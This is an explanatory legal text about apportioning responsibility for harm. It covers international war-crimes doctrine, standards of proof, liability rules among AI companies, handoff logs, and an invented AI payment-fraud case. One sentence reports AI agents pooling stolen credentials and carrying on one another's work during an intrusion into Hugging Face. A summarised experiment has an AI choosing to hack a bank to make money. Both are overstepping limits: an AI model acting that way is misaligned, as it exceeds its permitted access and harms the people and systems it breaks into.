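The most important recent case on common purpose is the trial of Hashim Thaçi, a former president of Kosovo. In 1998 and 1999 he was the political head of the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), which was fighting Serbian forces. He stood trial with three other KLA leaders at the Kosovo Specialist Chambers, a court in The Hague that is part of Kosovo's justice system but has international staff.

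On 16 September 2026 the judges convicted all four men of war crimes: the arbitrary detention of 385 people, the cruel treatment of 49, the torture of 303 and the murder of 96. Kosovo Specialist Chambers' *Hashim Thaçi and co-defendants found guilty of war crimes* (2026) explains that each man had contributed significantly to a common purpose of targeting people whom the KLA saw as opponents. These included rival Kosovo Albanians, alleged collaborators with Serbia, and some Roma and Serbs.

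| Defendant | Main posts | Some of what the judges found he did | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashim Thaçi | Head of the political directorate | Helped to devise the plan and carry it out; took part in detaining 13 parliamentarians and in the murder of Behajdin Allaqi | 25 years |
| Jakup Krasniqi | Spokesman and deputy commander | Encouraged crimes against opponents through orders and public statements | 25 years |
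| Kadri Veseli | Head of intelligence | Helped to identify and target opponents, often on the basis of rumour | 18 years |
| Rexhep Selimi | Inspector general | Tolerated serious violations; took part in detaining the parliamentarians | 13 years |

The judges acquitted all four of crimes against humanity. That charge requires a widespread or systematic attack on civilians, and the prosecution had not proved one beyond reasonable doubt. Even perfect evidence connecting Thaçi to the perpetrators could not have filled this gap in the crime base.

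Thaçi's lawyer, Luka Misetic, had concentrated on linkage in his closing argument in February 2026, reported in Prishtina Insight's *Thaci Defence Tells Hague Trial*. The Yugoslavia tribunal had acquitted Milan Milutinović, Serbia's wartime president, because he was a politician without effective control over the forces that committed crimes in Kosovo. Misetic asked how the political leader of a guerrilla group only a few months old could have had more control than the president of a state. He also asked why the prosecutors had left the KLA's chief of staff, who attended many meetings with Thaçi, out of the alleged enterprise.

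Lack of effective control is a good answer to a charge of superior responsibility but only a partial one to joint criminal enterprise, where contribution matters more than rank. The tribunal that acquitted Milutinović used joint criminal enterprise in the same trial to convict another politician, Yugoslavia's deputy prime minister Nikola Šainović. In Thaçi's case, the prosecutor Matt Halling denied that the defendants' contributions had been merely political. Prishtina Insight's *Hague Prosecution Insists KLA Leaders on Trial Directly Supported Crimes* reports his argument that interrogating, threatening and beating people cannot count as a "neutral contribution".

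The prosecutors had charged both forms of responsibility, but the court's account of each man's role mainly describes his contribution to the common purpose. When both forms are proved for the same crime, international judges usually convict for direct participation and treat the accused's authority as grounds for a heavier sentence. The convictions for common purpose therefore do not by themselves show that any of the four had effective control over the perpetrators. Some of the evidence would support either theory. According to Koha Jonë's *Trupi gjykues* (2026), Judge Charles Smith said that the accused had put loyal people in various posts to keep control within the KLA, and the power to appoint is one of the usual signs of effective control.

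### Whether common purpose stretches guilt too far

The Kosovar Centre for Security Studies' *KSC Discussion Paper* criticises the doctrine of joint criminal enterprise (JCE) for covering too many people. Defence lawyers make the same criticism when they joke that JCE stands for "just convict everyone". Thaçi's indictment included general staff members, zone and brigade commanders, soldiers and ministers in the enterprise, which covered almost the whole wartime KLA. Defining a group that broadly comes close to collective guilt, because belonging to the KLA starts to look like evidence of a crime.

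Critics have continued to make this argument since the verdict. Misetic says the judges went further than the prosecution by finding that part of the KLA leadership's purpose was to win independence through war crimes (Sufaj, 2026, *Misetic thotë se Specialja i shpalli në masë të madhe kriminale metodat*). The presiding judge had said the trial was not about the legitimacy of the KLA or its goal of independence. Trampe and Stephan (2026), in *Flawed, but Forward*, welcome the step towards accountability but think the judges interpreted joint criminal enterprise broadly, and see unresolved questions about the legality of the convictions.

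The criticism is weak for Thaçi, since the judges found that he had personally taken part in a murder. It is stronger for Selimi, because the judges accepted that his post gave him less authority than the others had, and part of the case against him was that he had tolerated violations. Under superior responsibility, the prosecution would have had to prove that he could have prevented or punished those violations, whereas his toleration could count as a contribution to a joint criminal enterprise without that proof. Selimi's lawyer denied that he had been a commander and that any joint enterprise had existed (Prishtina Insight's *Kosovo Ex-Guerrilla Leaders' Defence Claims Prosecution Failed to Prove Guilt*).

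Judges elsewhere have doubted the extended form in particular, because it can make a person guilty of murder who never wanted anyone to die. In 2010 the tribunal for the Khmer Rouge's crimes in Cambodia refused to apply it because it found too little basis for it in the law of the 1970s. The UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar rule in 2016 and held that foresight is only evidence of intent, not a substitute for it. According to Idrizi's *What Comes Next After the Conviction Of Kosovo's Former President?*, Thaçi and the other three were preparing to challenge their convictions, so the judgment is not yet settled authority.

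### Which doctrine suits AI

Common purpose will rarely help an investigator of AI harm. The only purpose the three companies in the retailer's case shared was to process refunds, which is lawful. The extended form does not help either, because foresight counts only against someone who has already joined a criminal plan. A developer that could foresee a misunderstanding between agents may have been negligent, but it had not joined such a plan.

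Cooperation between agents is not evidence that the people behind them share a purpose. OpenAI's agents pooled stolen credentials and continued one another's work during the Hugging Face intrusion, but the staff who had started them did not want a break-in. Common purpose becomes relevant when people agree on something unlawful and use agents to do it, as when two rival shops set up their pricing agents to keep prices high together. Ordinary conspiracy and competition laws already cover such agreements, so there is little reason to borrow a disputed doctrine from war crimes law.

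The rule on parallel superiors fits much better, since several companies often have the power to prevent the same harm. But a superior must also have known or had reason to know of the harm, and perhaps none of the three companies had reason to think that another company's agent would misread the word "valid".

Criminal guilt also does not have to be divided, so two generals can each be wholly guilty of the same massacre. But civil courts need a rule for sharing out the loss, because the retailer can recover its £1,000,000 only once.

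### How a loss of £1,000,000 would fall

Srinivasan lists three rules that legislators could choose between:

- **Joint and several liability.** The claimant can collect the whole loss from any liable company, which can then try to recover the others' shares from them. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets claimants do this when more than one company is liable for the same damage.
- **Proportional shares.** Each company pays only for its own share of the fault. Florida generally uses this rule in negligence cases, which is why Tesla owed 33% of the compensatory damages in *Benavides* and not the whole sum.
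- **A presumption against the coordinating agent's developer.** That developer bears primary responsibility unless it proves that it should not.

Hu and colleagues propose a fourth approach in a May 2026 paper. Each company that could have foreseen the harm bears a share of responsibility in proportion to its causal contribution. The shares must add up to 1, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degree-of-responsibility scores. Any share the companies do not bear becomes "residual institutional responsibility", which falls on bodies that had the authority and capacity to close the gap, for example through certification or a compensation scheme, but did not.

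Suppose a court holds all three companies liable and assigns 50% of the liability to the coordinating agent's developer, 30% to the document company and 20% to the payment company. The document company is insolvent and pays nothing.

| Rule | Coordinating agent's developer pays | Payment company pays | Retailer's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | £714,286 | £285,714 | £0 |
| Proportional | £500,000 | £200,000 | £300,000 |
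| Presumption | £800,000 | £200,000 | £0 |
| Hu and colleagues, if the payment company could not have foreseen the harm | £500,000 | £0 | £500,000, of which an institution should bear £200,000 |

In the first row, the two solvent companies split the missing £300,000 in the ratio of their own shares, 5 to 2. In the third, the coordinating agent's developer pays everything and then recovers £200,000 from the payment company. The last row shows the result if the payment company's 20% passes to an institution. The retailer would receive that money only if a fund existed to pay it, and the paper does not set one up.

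The presumption protects the retailer only while the coordinating agent's developer is solvent. If that developer were insolvent instead, the retailer could recover nothing through the presumption and would have to prove its case against the other two companies. Joint and several liability would still cover the whole loss, with the document company paying £600,000 and the payment company £400,000, but under proportional shares the retailer would lose £500,000.

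The usual objection to joint and several liability is that it can make a company pay far more than its share of the fault. If both other companies were insolvent, the payment company would owe £1,000,000 despite being only 20% responsible. Texas limits the rule to defendants who are more than 50% responsible. Under that limit, the rule would not apply to the coordinating agent's developer, which is exactly 50% responsible, and the retailer would be £300,000 short.

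The objection has some force when the claimant is a business that chose the system, such as the retailer, because it could have asked its supplier for a guarantee or proof of insurance. It has much less force when the victims are outsiders, such as customers whose addresses the agents leaked. They had no say in which agents the retailer used and could not have checked whether the companies were solvent. Joint and several liability is the better rule for them, and the companies can agree among themselves how to share the cost.

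The presumption may be most useful as a rule of evidence. The coordinating agent takes part in every exchange it starts, so its developer is well placed to keep a record, and the presumption would give the developer a strong reason to do so. But a small developer could end up paying for a defect in a large company's agent when the proof is in the large company's files. Courts that apply the presumption should therefore order the other companies to disclose their logs.

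### Records of each handoff

Proportional shares are guesswork without evidence of what each agent told the others. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff, the point at which one agent passes work to another. The record would show which agent acted, which company built it, what instructions it received and what output it produced. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. Much of the technology already exists. Google and Anthropic have published protocols that let agents and tools from different companies communicate, and OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, has published standard ways to record what agents do. Srinivasan thinks what's missing is a legal duty to use such technology.

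In the retailer's case, a handoff log would show that the document agent replied "valid" and that the coordinating agent approved the refund a second later. An investigator could find the misunderstanding within hours, but would also need the document company's manual and the coordinating developer's test results to decide who should have prevented it.

Hu and colleagues want companies to prepare some of that evidence before an agent goes into use. Each company would state its obligations to those who build on its product, and someone would map which components depend on which. They argue that voluntary effort will not be enough, because a company that tests how agents behave together pays for all of the testing, while every other company in the market also benefits. They cite a finding that more than 90% of the popular add-ons on ClawHub, a marketplace for extending AI agents, failed a security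 review.

Their worked example is less convincing. A monitor watches agents browse websites and flags patterns that often precede failure. It puts the risk at 51% after a badly aimed search and 43% after the agent leaves the site for an outside search engine. Hu and colleagues attribute the bad search to the add-on's developer, for not limiting what it retrieves, and the detour to the platform operator, for not blocking it. These percentages show that failure often follows such steps, but not that the steps caused it. The monitor also cannot identify who should have prevented a step, so the researchers made that judgment themselves.

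Their formula also has the same weakness as the but-for test when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the harm. It gives both companies a score of zero, and the whole loss becomes residual. A court would have to test the two faults together before using the formula.

Mandatory records would also cost money, which large companies could afford more easily than small ones. Hu and colleagues reply that the real obstacle to the use of agents is lack of trust, and that records would build it. This argument may hold for logging, which is fairly cheap. It is less convincing for another of their conditions, that someone test every combination of components that might run together, because 20 components have 1,048,555 combinations of two or more. A more realistic duty would be to test the common combinations and to stop a coordinating agent from handing money or personal data to an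 agent that its developer has never tested.

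## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

An investigator who has gathered evidence on all five links still has to decide whether it is strong enough, which depends on what the finding will be used for. A court needs less evidence to order a company to hand over its logs than to send one of its managers to prison.

### Standards of proof

Suppose police suspect that the manager who raised the payment limit at the refund shop did so to help the fraudsters. The table shows what evidence might meet each of five standards of proof. The International Criminal Court (ICC) uses the first three at successive stages of a case, and American courts use the last two in civil claims.

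| Standard | Decision | Evidence that might meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable grounds to believe | ICC arrest warrant (Article 58 of the Rome Statute) | He raised the limit a week before the fraud and recorded no reason |
| Substantial grounds to believe | Sending an ICC case to trial (Article 61) | He also telephoned one of the fraudsters that day |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction at the ICC (Article 66) | He also sent messages agreeing to take a share of the money |
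| More likely than not | Most civil claims | The telephone call, and no believable innocent explanation for it |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Punitive damages in Florida and many other states | The call, and an unexplained payment into his bank account |

The civil standard of proof varies between countries. English and Irish courts ask whether a fact is more likely than not to be true, but a German civil judge has to be convinced that it is true, which is stricter, at least in theory.

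Judges sometimes apply the trial standard of proof too early. In 2009, ICC judges refused to include genocide in the arrest warrant for Omar al-Bashir, then president of Sudan, because genocidal intent was only one of several reasonable conclusions from the evidence. The appeal judges reversed this in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of the Prosecutor* (2010). They reasoned that requiring intent to be the only reasonable conclusion meant requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt before an arrest. The court issued a second warrant that July, for genocide. Similarly, a regulator who wants an AI company's logs should not have to rule out every innocent explanation first, since that may be impossible without the logs.

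### The only reasonable inference

The stricter rule does apply at trial. Prosecutors usually have to prove intent with circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which judges infer another fact. The appeal judges in the Čelebići prison camp case held in 2001 that guilt "must be the only reasonable conclusion available". If the evidence also supports a reasonable conclusion consistent with innocence, the judges must acquit.

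IRMCT's *Circumstantial evidence*, a digest of rulings, includes several convictions that failed this test. Tharcisse Renzaho, the prefect of Kigali during the Rwandan genocide, had ordered the distribution of weapons and supported the roadblocks where killers murdered Tutsis. The trial judges inferred that he had also ordered the killings there. The appeal judges disagreed in 2011, because someone can support a roadblock, and even know that people will be killed at it, without ordering the killings. In 2013, appeal judges acquitted two Rwandan ministers, Justin Mugenzi and Prosper Mugiraneza, who had agreed to remove a prefect shortly before massacres in his region. The ministers might have had political or administrative reasons for removing him. An AI company that disbands a safety team just before a release may likewise have wanted to save money rather than hide a danger.

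Circumstantial evidence can be enough to support a finding. Nobody gave direct evidence of how Muharem Ramadani died in the Macedonian village of Ljuboten in 2001, but the trial judges concluded that police under Johan Tarčulovski's direction had killed him, and the appeal judges upheld that finding. A doubt also needs some basis in the evidence or in a gap in it, so a defendant cannot create one merely by suggesting that an unknown hacker might have altered the logs.

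The rulings in IRMCT's *Standard of proof* require judges to consider all the evidence together, because a weak witness may become convincing when a document supports her. But judges must then be sure of each fact essential to the conviction, and strong proof of some facts cannot make up for doubt about another. This is why the judges acquitted Thaçi of crimes against humanity while convicting him of war crimes.

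### The 200-metre rule in Gotovina's case

In August 1995 the Croatian army recaptured the Krajina, a region that Serb forces had held since 1991. General Ante Gotovina's artillery shelled four towns there, and Serb civilians fled in large numbers. In 2011 trial judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal sentenced Gotovina to 24 years in prison and the special police commander Mladen Markač to 18. They found that the two men had belonged to a joint criminal enterprise to drive Serbs out, mainly by shelling civilians.

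To decide what the gunners had been aiming at, the trial judges measured how far each shell had landed from a military target. They assumed that any shell within 200 metres had been meant for the target, and treated any shell further away as evidence of indiscriminate fire. But none of the evidence they discussed suggested a margin of 200 metres, as the appeal judges explained in a judgment published by ICTY (2012). Three witnesses had given estimates:

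| Witness | Estimated error | Problem with using it |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings, Dutch artillery expert | Up to 55 metres from internal causes, plus 18 to 60 for each outside factor, such as wind | He assumed a range of 14.5 km, and the Croatian guns were up to 27 km away |
| Marko Rajčić, Croatian artillery chief | About 70 to 75 metres | He apparently left out the outside factors |
| Andrew Leslie, UN officer | Up to 400 metres for a first shot | He was not testifying as an artillery expert, and it was unclear which factors he had considered |

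The trial judges had also used the same margin for all four towns, although the distance to the guns varied by up to eight kilometres and some of the weapons were less accurate than others. ICTY reports that all five appeal judges thought it was wrong to treat every impact beyond 200 metres as evidence of an unlawful attack.

The judges split three to two over the consequences. The majority held that, without a reliable margin of error, they could not rule out that every shell had been aimed at a lawful target. Gotovina's lawyers calculated that, with Leslie's margin of 400 metres, only 13 impacts would have been too far from a lawful target, and the prosecution did not dispute the number. In Knin, the most heavily shelled town, the gunners might also have been firing at moving tanks and trucks.

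The other evidence included an order to put the towns "under artillery fire" and the record of a planning meeting at which Gotovina said his forces could destroy Knin in a few hours. But the order could have referred to military targets inside the towns, and the remark could have been a boast about firepower. The trial judges had relied on the impact analysis to resolve these ambiguities. After rejecting that analysis, the majority found the remaining evidence too weak and acquitted both men on all counts.

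Judges Carmel Agius and Fausto Pocar dissented. The prosecution's best argument was that some shells had landed 700 or 800 metres from any known target, which even Leslie's margin would not explain. The majority answered that the gunners might have been firing at moving vehicles, which is possible but rather generous to the defence. The majority's criticism of the 200-metre rule is much harder to dispute.

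### The missing policy in the Gbagbo case

Laurent Gbagbo refused to give up the presidency of Côte d'Ivoire after the 2010 election, and months of violence followed. ICC prosecutors argued that five violent incidents formed a pattern that revealed a policy of attacking his opponents' supporters. They called 82 witnesses, whose evidence took up most of the 231 days of hearings.

Gbagbo and his co-accused, Charles Blé Goudé, then argued that there was no case to answer. In January 2019 the trial judges agreed by two to one and acquitted them without hearing the defence case, as *Why the ICC acquitted Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé* (2019) explains.

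In the ICC's *Gbagbo and Blé Goudé case* (2019), the majority did not doubt that people had committed crimes in the five incidents. It asked who was criminally responsible for them, and found the mostly circumstantial evidence too weak to support the prosecution's inferences. It also found that the incidents did not establish a pattern from which it could infer a policy, and thought the prosecution had told a one-sided story that left out facts needed to understand the main politicians' motives. The third judge, Olga Herrera Carbuccia, believed a reasonable court could have convicted on this evidence.

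The ICC's appeal judges upheld the acquittals in *The Prosecutor v. Laurent Gbagbo and Charles Blé Goudé* (2021) by three to two. They held that a case should continue past the end of the prosecution's evidence only if that evidence could already prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and that judges may consider the credibility of witnesses when deciding this. Prosecutors therefore cannot count on the defence case to fill a gap in their own.

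### Inferring a design fault from a pattern of outputs

People who suspect a design fault in an AI system often argue like the prosecutors in these two cases. They collect harmful outputs and infer a common cause. Suppose twelve shops complain that their refund agents paid false claims, and all twelve agents use the same model. If one integrator built them all, its instructions could be the cause just as easily as the model. The model becomes a much better explanation if five integrators built the agents, each with its own instructions.

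Complaints are also a poor guide to how often a system fails. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth over nH Predict, an algorithm that predicts how much care elderly patients will need after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm to deny care despite knowing that its error rate was 90%, and that the company counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions.

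The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. If patients appealed 1% of denials and won 90% of those appeals, the appeals would prove errors in only 0.9% of all denials. The error rate for the other 99% would be unknown. A doctor could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of denials that nobody had appealed.

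Before inferring a design fault, an investigator should therefore do four things:

1. Count the system's correct outputs as well as its harmful ones.
2. Find out from tests how often this version, with these settings, fails in normal use. A rule such as "more than 1% wrong means a defect" needs evidence for the 1%, and the right figure may differ between versions.
3. Check other explanations, for example by replaying the run with different instructions or a different model.
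4. Ask what the remaining evidence would prove if the pattern turned out to be wrong.

A civil claimant only needs to show that a design fault is more likely than not, so the claim can succeed even if there is another reasonable explanation. But an invented threshold like the 200 metres is a weakness under any standard of proof.

### Whom people tend to blame

Judges, jurors and investigators also have intuitions about who is to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for one way these intuitions can be wrong. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice had blocked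 the speed sensors, and the autopilot suddenly handed control to the pilots, but public attention concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

A more recent possible example is the 2018 crash in Arizona, the first in which a self-driving vehicle killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, which was testing the car, but they charged its safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Police had concluded that she was streaming a television show on her phone, so she bore some of the blame. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety culture.

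Killoran and Park are more concerned that the public will blame the AI system because it is visible and seems to act like a person. They argue that complaints about the machine can still be useful clues. For instance, "I couldn't change what it decided" suggests that the design has taken too much authority away from people. An investigator can use such complaints to decide what to examine, but not as evidence of who was at fault.

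Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested these intuitions in five online experiments in Britain and the United States. The first had 50 participants and the others about 160 each. Participants read a short story in which hackers' methods were used to steal millions from a bank, with a user and an AI system playing different parts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. The table gives the average ratings for cause from the second and third experiments.

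| Story | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 |
| The user asks the AI to make money quickly, and it chooses hacking | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| The AI tells the human to hack the bank | 84 | 56 |
| The AI asks the human to make money quickly, and he chooses hacking | 93 | 27 |

When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants saw the human as the main cause in either role. When the second party chose to hack, participants held that party mainly responsible, though they held a human more responsible than an AI. Average blame for choosing to hack was 94 for the human and 74 for the AI.

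The fourth experiment added the developer. In one version, the user had ordered the hacking, and the developer had seen the danger in its own tests but released the model anyway. Participants thought the developer had caused the loss about as much as the user had. In the other version, the user had only asked for money and gone shopping, and the developer had not tested the model properly. Participants thought the developer had caused the loss about as much as the AI had. They gave the developer similar ratings in both versions, although many laws treat ignoring a known danger as worse than failing to look for one.

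Adding the developer also lowered the ratings for the user, but barely changed those for the AI. This is some evidence against a moral crumple zone, at least when people know what the developer did. After a real accident, people may hear about the operator's mistake on the first day but not learn about the developer's tests until a year later.

In the fifth experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user still only asked for money, but participants rated him 25 on average as a cause, compared with 51 when the story described a single system. The two figures come from separate groups of participants, but the gap is large. A defendant could therefore benefit just by describing the technology in more detail.

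These experiments have no correct answers, so most of the ratings are not errors. People can reasonably blame a human more than a machine for the same act. The participants also read a few paragraphs in which the facts were certain, whereas a jury hears disputed evidence and discusses it. Still, the effect of splitting the AI into parts is hard to justify, because the user had done the same thing either way. Investigators can guard against it by asking the same questions about every party, in similar detail, before deciding who was at fault.

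### A worked case

This case is invented. An Irish machinery wholesaler (the deployer) uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. On 22 September it loses €480,000 to a forger, and it sues the integrator that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model. They reply that the wholesaler was itself at fault. The main facts are:

- **March and June:** Two other customers tell the integrator that the agent accepted new bank details from a forged letter.
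- **April:** The developer publishes a test in which its model accepted forged letters in 12 of 100 trials.
- **1 September:** The wholesaler removes the rule that a person must approve any payment above €10,000, because approvals are slowing its payments down.
- **22 September, 10:00:** A forged letter arrives, and a supplier's bank details change. The system sends an alert to the finance team.
- **10:05 to 10:35:** Four payments of €120,000 leave the wholesaler's account, ten minutes apart.
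- **10:40:** A clerk opens the alert, which has gone unread for 40 minutes.

The integrator denies that its agent sent the payments. The agent and four other programs, all from unrelated suppliers, held the password to the payment account. If nothing else distinguishes the five programs, the odds that the agent sent the payments are 1:4, a probability of 20%.

The investigator then finds an entry under the agent's name in the integrator's log that matches the bank's record of the payments. Checks on earlier payments show such a match for 90% of those the agent made and for 3% of those the other programs made, because the log server sometimes attaches the wrong name. The match is therefore 30 times likelier if the agent acted. This number is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is:

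new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

So the odds become 1/4 × 30, or 7.5 to 1. The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one, which is 7.5/8.5, or about 88%. A common mistake is to treat the ratio of 30 as the odds, which would give 97% and ignore the four other programs.

Next, the bank finds in its own records that the payment orders came from the agent's usual network address. That is true of 80% of the agent's payments and 4% of the others', a ratio of 20. If the two items of evidence are independent, the odds become 7.5 × 20 = 150 to 1, a probability of about 99.3%.

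The two records are independent if, whichever program acted, a mistake in one does not make a mistake in the other more likely. This is plausible here because the bank and the integrator keep separate records. If the second item had instead been another file on the integrator's log server, the investigator could not multiply by 20, because a server error that attached the agent's name to someone else's payment would probably appear in both files.

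The second ratio should compare how likely the second match is under each explanation, given the first match. Suppose half of the false matches in the first file come from a server fault that affects both files, and that after such a fault the second file matches 80% of the time, the same rate as when the agent did act. If another program acted, the chance of a second match is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 4% = 42%. The ratio is 80/42, or about 1.9, and the odds rise only to about 14:1, or 93%. If every false match in the first file came from that fault, the second file would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 88%.

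The result also depends on the starting odds. If a hundred programs had held the password, the starting odds would have been 1:99, and even two independent items of evidence would have raised them to only about 6:1, a probability of about 86%.

Courts rarely calculate in this way. In *R v Adams* (1996), the English Court of Appeal disapproved of asking jurors to combine evidence with a formula. The calculation is useful mainly because the investigator has to count the alternatives and check whether two records share a source of error. A probability of 99.3% does not automatically amount to proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2008, the appeal judges in the case of the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić rejected "high degree of probability" as a description of that standard. They asked instead whether any reasonable explanation other than guilt remained.

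The investigator now sets out the evidence on each link.

| Link | Wholesaler (deployer) | Integrator | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Its agent sent the payments: about 99% | It built the agent, according to the contract | It trained the model, according to its billing records |
| Cause | Likely: under the old rule, staff had questioned nine of the last ten changes to bank details | Very likely: the money left in 70 of 100 replays without an automatic check on new bank details, and in 7 of 100 with one | Unknown: nobody has replayed the run with a model that resists forged letters better |
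| Control | Strong: it set the approval rule and could pause the agent | Strong: it could update every customer's agent, and added the check two days after the fraud | Partial: it could retrain or withdraw the model, but could not see or stop these payments |
| Knowledge | Moderate: the purpose of the approval rule was obvious, and the alert arrived before the first payment | Strong: two reports described the same fault | Strong on the general weakness, but no sign that it knew about this agent |
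| Failure to act | Strong on the approval rule, less certain on the alert | Strong: it closed both reports without fixing the fault or warning other customers | Weak: it published the danger, and nobody has identified a better fix that was available |

The approval rule and the automatic check would each probably have stopped the payments, so leaving out either one was a cause. The unread alert was a separate failure with a smaller effect. If the clerk had opened it at 10:10 and paused the agent, the first payment would still have gone out, but the wholesaler would have kept the other €360,000.

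The finding should not reduce the table to one overall percentage. If five independent links were each 80% likely, the chance that all five were true would be only 33%. In practice the links are seldom independent. Civil courts usually avoid the problem of a low combined probability by asking whether each element is more likely than not, but a reader still needs to know which link is weakest. The finding should also name the measure each party failed to take, as the majority in Bemba's case required.

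### A model finding

For a civil court, the finding might read as follows:

1. **Standard and identity.** We ask whether each fact is more likely than not. We are confident, at about 99%, that the wholesaler's agent sent the four payments. This figure assumes that the integrator's log and the bank's records are independent. It would fall to about 88% if the bank had copied the network address from the integrator.
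2. **The integrator was negligent.** Our confidence is high. After the June report at the latest, it should have added a check on new bank details or warned its customers. We have not seen the internal messages about the two reports, which would show who decided to close them and why.
3. **The wholesaler was also negligent.** Our confidence is high that it should not have removed the approval rule without putting another safeguard in its place, and moderate that the rule would have prevented the loss. The evidence for the latter is only ten earlier cases. We make no finding about the alert, because we have not seen the staff rota or the records of how many false alarms the team received.
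4. **The case against the developer is not proved.** It knew of the weakness and told the public. We do not know whether it could have made the model safer by September, or whether a safer model would have refused this letter. Its training records and a replay with a later model could change this finding.
5. **Criminal liability.** We have found no evidence that anyone at the three companies meant to help the forger. This finding should not be used as proof of a crime.
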